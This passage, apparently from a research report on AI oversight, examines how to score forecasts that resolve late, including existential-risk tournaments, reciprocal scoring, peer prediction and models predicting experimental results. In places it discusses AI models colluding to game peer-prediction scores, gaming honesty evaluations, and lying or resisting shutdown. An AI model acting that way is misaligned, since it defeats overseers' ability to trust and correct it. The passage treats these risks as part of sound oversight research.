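If developers do train on consistency, an overseer needs checks that the model wasn't trained on. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary generate checks the model is likely to fail, much as the search algorithm did with Leela's chess positions. An overseer can generate new checks of this kind for any forecast, however distant. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and the sure profit averaged between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

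## Scoring forecasts whose answers lie decades away

A consistency check works as well on a forecast about the year 2100 as on one about next week, but a forecast can pass the check and still be wrong. Nobody can wait until 2100 to grade an overseer, so researchers have looked for quicker measurements that could substitute for the outcome. Much of the evidence on how well these substitutes work comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about threats to humanity.

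### Experts and superforecasters on the year 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the 172 questions resolved within about two years, and others will resolve in 2030, 2050 or 2100. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts as they worked in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

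Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the main questions in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. The first two rows come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in the last row are AI specialists.

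| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about these risks. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

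Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. When the institute surveyed members of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% among respondents who gave percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who gave odds and saw different examples. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but acknowledged that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of unlikely events.

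Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months to persuade others and could earn money by doing so, but neither side materially changed the other's views. They explain this by saying that people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their distant and near forecasts would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes later.

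The format may partly explain why participants' views converged so little. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and another often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. But a smaller follow-up, in which people spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, also produced very little convergence.

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed a way to pay for good persuasion. It scores an explanation by how much it improves its readers' forecasts. If a reader's forecast is *p* before reading and *p* + Δ afterwards, and the outcome is *y*, the explanation earns

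(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²,

averaged over readers. An explanation that moves someone from 0.30 to 0.50 earns 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.16 if it doesn't. This is the before-and-after comparison from a full oversight test, with an explanation as the help. It can't score an argument about 2100, though, because it needs *y*.

### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

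| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long stories) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But all four outcomes came from rapid progress in the same kind of model, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On climate technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected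 faster change in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed in near-term accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

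The questions may have been a poor test of insight, however. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

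Accuracy on the resolved short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about risk in 2100, so the institute could not use it, as it had hoped, to tell whose long-run forecasts to trust. Accurate forecasters disagree about 2100 as much as inaccurate ones do. The results leave open whether short-run skill carries over to long-run forecasts.

Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that human-level general AI exists (superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%). But even waiting until 2100 might not settle the main dispute. The superforecasters gave a 91% probability that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the experts gave 80%. If none happens, someone who initially trusted both groups equally should be 53% confident in the superforecasters.

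### Reciprocal scoring

For questions resolving after 2030, the tournament paid people partly for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve. The method divides skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. The score is available as soon as both teams have answered.

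The method assumes that the easiest way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to work out the true one. Karger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, so any of these numbers would work if everyone chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect that doing the same would lead them to her answer, they can win only by modelling too. The organisers therefore need forecasters with good records, and everyone has to know about those records.

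An expected bias in the other team breaks the link with the truth. In their model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. Suppose the weights are *α* and *π*, the forecaster's own estimate is *t*, and they expect the others to be too high by *b*. They will do best by reporting

*f* = *t* + *πb* / (*α* + *π*).

If the forecaster expects no bias in the others' reports, the best report is *t*, the forecaster's own belief. If matching the others counts three times as much as being right, and the forecaster expects them to be ten points too high, the best report is 7.5 points above *t*. A bigger prize makes people work harder but also increases this distortion.

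The method can also waste private knowledge. Someone who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language gains nothing by using it unless the other team will find it too. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams solve this, because if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, all 50 will miss it about 61% of the time. Anyone who does find it also has to convince the rest of the team.

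In June 2021, they tested the method on questions that resolved within a month. They asked people recruited online for ten forecasts about the end of June, on subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, and 1,284 remained after exclusions. One group was told that the five most accurate people would win $100 each, another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. Everyone gave five points on a range of possible values. The table shows the median error for the middle value and for all five, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

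| Group | Error, middle value | Error, all five values | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, paying people to match the superforecasters worked as well as paying them for accuracy (*p* = 0.40). On the other measure, it worked slightly worse (*p* = 0.03) but still better than no incentive.

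This is good evidence that people will make an effort when their target is another group's forecast. It is much weaker evidence about distant questions. The superforecasters on the panel produced forecasts worth matching because they were competing for accuracy themselves and knew the answers would arrive within weeks. In a tournament about 2100, the outcome comes too late to give either group that incentive. The experiment also tested only one direction of matching, since the superforecasters weren't trying to match anyone.

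In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that well-informed people worry less, because superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters but no better at predicting experts. Many of the superforecasters already knew each other from years of discussing forecasts. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but they were more wrong on the AI questions that have since resolved.

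### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that compare what people say about each other's answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) propose peer prediction as a way for a layperson to find out which of two experts, or two AI models, knows more.

In the simplest version, Alice and Bob each answer a question and also predict the other's answer. The rule rates Alice as the stronger expert if she predicts Bob's answer correctly and he fails to predict hers. The idea is that someone who knows more can work out what a less informed person will say, but not the other way round.

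Qiu and colleagues give the example of a geometry puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The smaller circle turns four times, three because the larger circumference is three times its own and one more because it goes around a circle. Most people miss the extra turn and answer three. The puzzle appeared in an American college admission test in 1982, and the people who set it got it wrong. Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will too. Only Alice has predicted the other's answer correctly, so the rule picks her, and the person applying it doesn't need to know any geometry.

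The rule assumes that both people are honest. It also assumes that they reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Without this second assumption, it can favor a person with unfounded beliefs. A person who thinks the Earth is flat knows that others will say it is round, but few of them will expect anyone to say it is flat. Similarly, a forecaster who gives human extinction a 90% chance can predict that a colleague will say 1%, while the colleague expects the first forecaster to say something close to 1% too. The rule would rate the first forecaster more highly whether that person had discovered something or made a mistake.

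A model may also have reason to answer dishonestly. If developers rewarded it for predicting others and for being hard to predict, it could answer the real question at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider a version with an interpreter, Carol, who reads Alice's answer and then predicts Bob's. Alice scores higher when Carol predicts better, so she gains by sharing knowledge that bears on Bob's answer but has no reason to mention anything that only she knows. Alice, Bob and Carol could also agree on a code that gives them all high scores without answering honestly. A large and varied group would make both problems less likely, but the researchers say this remedy does not satisfy them.

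Collusion is a greater danger with AI systems than with people, because two copies of one model can predict each other's forecasts without communicating. Under reciprocal scoring, both would get nearly perfect scores even when they made the same mistake.

Studies with human participants have covered only much easier questions than these. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which a related method made answers to online surveys more honest. They also cite a trial by Court and colleagues, without a control group, in which 167 people forecast box-office revenue by guessing each other's guesses.

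### Early indicators

A third substitute is to find events that will resolve within a few years and should change what people believe about the distant future. Unlike the other two, this method uses real outcomes, but it depends on the early event being connected with the later one and on people recognising that connection in advance.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest a measure for choosing such events. Forecasters say how likely the distant outcome *X* is if an early event *A* happens, and how likely it is if *A* doesn't happen. The measure is

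evidence ratio = |average P(*X* given *A*) − average P(*X* given not *A*)| / (*ε* + average spread),

where the spread is how much forecasters disagree with each other in each case, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one of their illustrations, *A* is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and *X* is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters might give *X* a 45% chance if *A* happens and 10% if it doesn't. If their answers typically varied by seven points in each case, the ratio would be about 35/7 = 5. If *A* is the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, the two forecasts are the same and the ratio is zero.

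A high ratio shows that forecasters expect the event to change their minds, but they may be wrong about what it implies. The ratio also leaves out how likely the event is, which the proposal deals with separately. Its example is a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly change everyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction but is so unlikely that asking about it would probably teach nobody anything. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would change the estimate very little.

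In the smaller follow-up mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for good indicators, meaning questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most. Karger told Rodriguez that the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25.

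One of the strongest questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said a positive finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only about a 1% chance of one by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would come. If the sceptics expect it after 2100, little that happens by 2030 could prove them wrong.

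### Does short-range skill carry over?

Every substitute depends in some way on people with good short-range records, and it isn't clear how far their skill extends. The research that identified superforecasters used questions that resolved quickly. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the designers of that research also chose events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, because very easy and very hard questions don't separate good forecasters from bad ones. They also concede that the benefits of selecting and training forecasters may run out for rarer events, though neither they nor their critics know at what point.

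Evidence from real long-range forecasts is rare. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that old forecasts are often too vague to score, and that statistics collected reliably when a forecast was made may no longer exist when it comes due. A resolution rule that seems reliable for a question due next June may therefore fail for one due in 2060.

One surviving set of forecasts dates from 1988 and 1997, when Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about changes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. So knowledge can still help at long range, at least on some subjects. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and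 accuracy may fade sooner on faster-moving ones such as AI. Comparing specialists with generalists tests the value of knowing a subject, not whether the best forecasters one year ahead are still the best at 25.

Simulated worlds might provide an answer sooner. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over centuries. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, so they see a range of outcomes instead of the single one that history provides. The institute aims to test forecasts about causes, but the same games could show whether forecasters who do well ten turns ahead also do well two hundred turns ahead. However, a game has fixed rules, and forecasting the real world in 2100 is difficult largely because its rules may change.

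### The record on AI

The forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 missed within months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

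Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. But the superforecasters of 2022 gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and the four AI outcomes an average of 9.7%, which fits the yearly underestimates that Alexander describes. Some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem. Still, repeated errors in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck, and these were short-range forecasts by people and systems with excellent records on other subjects.

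Such errors affect forecasts for 2100 too. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that general AI as capable as people would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. If AI is progressing faster than the superforecasters expected, their own reasoning implies a higher risk than they first gave. The two groups would still disagree, since the specialists' estimate would be six times the superforecasters'.

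The Millennium Problem forecast also shows what the substitutes would have rewarded. Suppose one forecaster had believed in June that the chance was 40%. Under reciprocal scoring, that person would have earned a perfect score by answering 5%, which was what everyone else thought. Once the proof appeared, 5% received a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better, and 40% would have received 0.36. Peer prediction might have picked out this forecaster, who could predict the others' answers when they didn't expect 40%. But it would have picked out someone who said 40% for no good reason just as readily.

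### Letting a later AI decide

Some people working on forecasting have proposed having a future AI do the judging. A person or model recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of the time will grade it on a numerical scale. Forecasters predict that grade now. Instead of fixing a date, the organisers could wait until they consider an AI good enough to do the grading.

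A later judge could grade answers to questions that have no natural resolution, such as whether a research plan was sound or an argument valid. The judge would also know what had happened since the forecast. Grading a random subset of forecasts is enough to reward honest forecasting, as in the replication markets.

The weakness is that someone has to decide which AI to trust. If people could already tell whether an AI more capable than themselves was judging well, they would have solved much of the problem the grades are meant to help with. If they can't, they may choose an evaluator that is merely persuasive, or one trained to please them. An evaluator developed from today's models may also share their mistakes, and would then give high grades to the answers that most need correcting.

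Forecasters would also be predicting a judge's opinion instead of the truth, as with Elizabeth Van Nostrand's verdicts. Even a very capable judge would have to estimate what would have happened under a strategy that nobody followed, with no outcome to check the estimate against.

Including some questions that have resolved by the time of grading would help. Suppose the judge graded a thousand old forecasts without access to the outcomes, and a hundred of them had already resolved. Its accuracy on those hundred would give some reason to trust or distrust its other grades. The organisers would have to keep the outcomes from the judge even though its training data probably included them, which is the same leakage problem that affects backtests.

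## Predicting the results of unpublished research

Many experiments produce results within weeks or months, so researchers can grade forecasts about them against real outcomes instead of the substitutes needed for forecasts about 2100. Predicting experimental results also resembles work that AI companies increasingly give their models, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Someone overseeing that work has to decide whether to believe the model before the results are known.

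Experts often disagree about results beforehand. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), groups of five researchers predicted which of two methods would work better. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had voted at random. The random figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

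### Neuroscience and social science

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared neuroscientists with language models on an early test called BrainBench. The researchers took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The 171 neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers inferred each model's choice from how well it predicted each version, word by word, and counted the better-predicted version as its answer.

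It isn't clear how much of this is foresight. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two abstracts, so they were using information about the methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and Wen and colleagues consider the task easy because even a small model can exceed 80%. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also easier than working out what an experiment might find.

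People and models also found different questions hard on BrainBench. The correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A human overseer may therefore catch errors that a second model would miss.

In social science, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, as good as or better than human forecasts. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. A high correlation still allows every prediction to be too large,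 and models do tend to overestimate effects in social science, according to Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*

### Machine-learning experiments

Wen and colleagues took their questions from AI conference papers. Each question described two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding papers from before June 2024. The system picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

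The comparison with people used only 45 pairs, all about language models. The majority vote of five experts, who each spent about nine minutes per pair, was right on 22 (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. Models without the special training scored about 50%. They may have had some ability, although Wen and colleagues describe that score as no better than guessing. Each model answered twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and got credit only if both answers were right, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%.

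They also tested the system on ideas whose results had never been online. Half the ideas came from an AI system and half from researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. The system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill on unpublished work.

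Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so both models' training data may have included text about some of the winners. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over to a separate set of papers from 2024 onwards.

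Other recent studies run their own experiments instead of using published papers. Bansal and colleagues had AI models propose and make changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. Half the time they asked for improvements, and half the time for changes that would make the program worse. Five models then predicted the program's new score from the code and a description of the change. In the table, *R*² is the share of variation that the predictions and outcomes have in common, and a slope of 1 would mean that predicted changes were the right size on average.

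| Model | *R*² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.94 for identifying toxic comments but 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. No people made predictions, so the study doesn't show whether a human overseer would have predicted the results more accurately.

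One advantage of computer experiments is that researchers can repeat them to measure irreducible uncertainty. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, then reran 24 of them nine times each with different random starting points. Predicting that each score will be the same as in the previous experiment gives an error of 0.608 on their measure. A forecaster who knew each experiment's average result would still have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error is about halfway between these two figures, so much of it is avoidable.

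The same project had human experts and models design experiments, and Opus 5.5 reached good results with less compute than the best expert attempts. But the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A human overseer could usefully check for this mistake, even when supervising a model that is better at choosing what to try.

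An overseer may also not need to see everything the model has read. In *rTaste* (2026), six models proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Although the models had done their own reading and searching, their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that saw only the paper and the written plans. Each condition ran only once, and no people took part.

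### Knowing which results are predictable

An overseer who can't predict results better than a model may still be able to tell when to trust the model's predictions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Each question took about 18 hours of expert time to write. Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, got between 14% and 26% of the questions right without web access. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20% right.

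The experts and the models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. But the models' accuracy rose with the experts' ratings, so the experts could tell which questions the models were more likely to answer correctly. Three-quarters of these experts had doctorates, and the study doesn't show whether a non-expert could do the same.

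Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, but their results are hard to interpret. They built questions from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from a list 79.2% of the time, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

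GPT-5.4 did barely better, at 50.3%, on advances from before its training data ended. Since it may have read about many of those advances, a lack of foresight can't fully explain its poor results. The questions may be part of the problem. Many questions with the answer "no" were altered versions of a published finding, and one paper's result doesn't rule out that another laboratory found the altered version.

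### The experiments nobody publishes

Published results are a biased sample of experiments, because failures often go unreported and papers that introduce a method usually show it beating the alternatives. A model that learns from the literature may therefore learn to predict which results get published instead of which methods work.

Suppose one experiment in five succeeds, and researchers publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Two-thirds of published experiments will then be successes. A forecaster who gives every experiment a 67% chance of success will be calibrated on published work, but will have a Brier score of 0.38 over all experiments, compared with 0.16 for someone who always says 20%. An overseer of AI research has to judge the full set, including the many ideas that will fail.

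Asking which of two methods did better gives some protection, because both results appear in the same paper. But one method is often the authors' own, and a model that recognises it can simply choose it. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods didn't mislead it. However, it was less accurate when the simpler or less specialised method won, and they could not rule out that it relied on such cues. It was also less accurate on unpublished ideas, which selection could explain, but 33 cases are too few to tell.

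The best remedy is to run every proposed experiment and count all the results, as Bansal and colleagues and *rTaste* tried to do. This removes the publication filter but not every kind of selection. Bansal and colleagues requested harmful changes half the time, so their mix of successes and failures was artificial, and a model may have been able to guess from a description whether the change was meant to be harmful.

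### From a question to a score

One study has already come close to testing oversight on unpublished results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) used 24 results from an experiment on reactions to men and women who show anger at work. The researchers knew the results but had not published them. At the University of Auckland, 223 participants forecast the results alone, then revised their forecasts using either a GPT-4 chatbot or a web search.

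The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but the two improvements didn't differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than web search. GPT-4 alone had a median error of 0.09, the same as a group of 119 researchers. Participants would have done much better by submitting its forecasts unchanged.

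A similar test could use a real machine-learning case from Bansal and colleagues. A program that classifies text has an error of 0.432, and an AI model proposes adding a second program and averaging the two programs' predictions. The researchers ask whether this will bring the error below 0.40. They run the experiment and keep the result private.

The overseer has never studied machine learning and starts at 50%. The AI adviser, which hasn't seen the result, says 85% and explains that averaging tends to cancel out mistakes that the two programs make separately. The overseer asks what could go wrong and learns that averaging helps little if both programs make the same mistakes. After checking a few examples, the overseer settles on 75%. The error turns out to be 0.361, so the answer is yes. The overseer's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.0625, but copying the adviser's forecast would have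 given a better score of 0.0225.

Cases where the adviser is wrong are more informative about oversight. Suppose the adviser predicts whether each of 100 changes will help, with 82% confidence in each prediction, and is right about 82 of them. An overseer who copies it gets a Brier score of 0.148. A second overseer finds fault with ten predictions, six of which are wrong. This overseer gives those ten a 40% chance of being right and the other ninety 87%, and scores 0.128. A third overseer also lowers ten predictions to 40%, but chooses them at random and leaves the rest at 82%. This overseer would score about 0.165 on average, which is worse than copying.

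### Finished projects and correlated results

Predicting a score is far easier than much of what a researcher does. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much researchers can learn about a more capable model from an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned one.

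They suggest using research that was completed after a model's training data ended, because such projects involve many hard judgments but their results are now known. In one version, a model receives a project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point and tries to continue the work, and experimenters compare its progress with that of people. In another, non-experts try to solve a problem that has already been solved, with help from AI agents. Experimenters vary how the team is organised and how it reviews its work, and measure how often each arrangement reaches the correct result.

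Project records are useful because they include dead ends that the final paper leaves out. But limiting the records to finished projects excludes many failures, and using them requires the same precautions against leakage as any backtest. A correct final result also doesn't prove that every judgment along the way was sound, since a team could reach it by luck or through two errors that cancelled out.

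Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing models on sets of correlated events. They worry that a safety assessment may combine many studies that depend on the same assumption. Ten papers that each suggest a model has no hidden goals could all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption, even though together they look like strong evidence.

Ordinary forecasting scores can miss this kind of error. Suppose five experiments rely on the same measuring technique, which has a 70% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each experiment has a 90% chance of success, and if not, 20%. The overall chance for each experiment is

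0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

A forecaster who says 69% for each experiment is right about every one of them taken singly. But a forecaster who also treats them as independent will put the chance that all five fail at 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%. The true chance is

0.7 × 0.1⁵ + 0.3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 9.8%,

more than thirty times as high. A test therefore has to ask about combinations as well, for example whether all five experiments will fail. It could also reveal the first result and ask for new forecasts of the other four. After one failure, the chance that the technique is sound drops from 70% to about 23%, and the chance of success for each remaining experiment drops from 69% to about 36%. A forecaster who still says 69% has missed the connection.

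### Predicting honesty evaluations

Because predictions of experimental results are easy to score, developers could also train models to make them and hope that the skill carries over to harder judgments. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the task that matters is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the easier "training proxy" is predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. The two tasks look similar, and learning to predict the results might teach a model a good deal about what makes other models honest or dishonest.

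They warn that the proxy is no better than the evaluations it uses. For example, an evaluation might ask models factual questions in situations where they have nothing to gain by lying. A forecasting model could learn to predict every score on it without being able to predict which models would lie to avoid being shut down. Its forecasts would resolve quickly and score well because they predict the evaluation result, not honesty. Replication markets have the same weakness when a faulty study replicates.

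More questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Testing the model only on evaluations published after its training would rule out memorisation, but its success would be just as misleading if the new evaluations had the same blind spot. Training a model to predict results could also do some harm, because a model that can predict which answers an evaluation counts as honest can pass it by giving those answers.

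Researchers can partly test whether such training carries over by using a harder task whose answer they know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training models on different proxies and comparing them on finished research projects that postdate their training data. Older, weaker models would be convenient because more finished research postdates their training data. The comparison would show which proxies help on those projects, but researchers would still need a reason to expect the same result for alignment, where they can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues think that reason could come from a theory that reliably predicts how training on one task affects another, or from better ways to judge the harder task directly, such as scalable oversight.

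## How chance limits what resolved questions can show

In almost every delayed-resolution task, a good judgment can score badly by chance, but how often this happens varies widely between tasks. Chance matters little in protein prediction, where the main worry is measurement error. Machine-learning experiments vary from run to run, but researchers can repeat them and average the results. A replication usually happens once, and it can easily fail even when the effect is real. Elections, wars and share-price movements also happen once, and the best possible forecast of them may be close to 50%. Live tournaments, backtests and debates about open questions all depend on events like these, so chance limits them most.

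### The cost of a ten-point error

Let *p* be an event's true chance, meaning the best estimate that the available information allows, and let *q* be the forecast. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is the penalty for the forecaster's error. Because this penalty is a square, it is very small when the error is small.

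Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and an overseer forecasts 60%. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, the overseer scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster would say 50% and score 0.25 either way. On any one question, the overseer is equally likely to beat the perfect forecaster by 0.09 or lose by 0.11. The overseer does worse by 0.1² = 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.10, so the noise on each question is ten times as large as the average difference.

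The usual standard for a well-designed study is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. That takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.01² = 784

independent questions, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of this formula for tests of language models. For a forecast compared with the true chance, it becomes *n* = 7.84 × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q* − *p*)². In the table, the last column is for events with a true chance of 10% and forecasts that are too high.

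| Error | Penalty per question | Questions needed, true chance 50% | Questions needed, true chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
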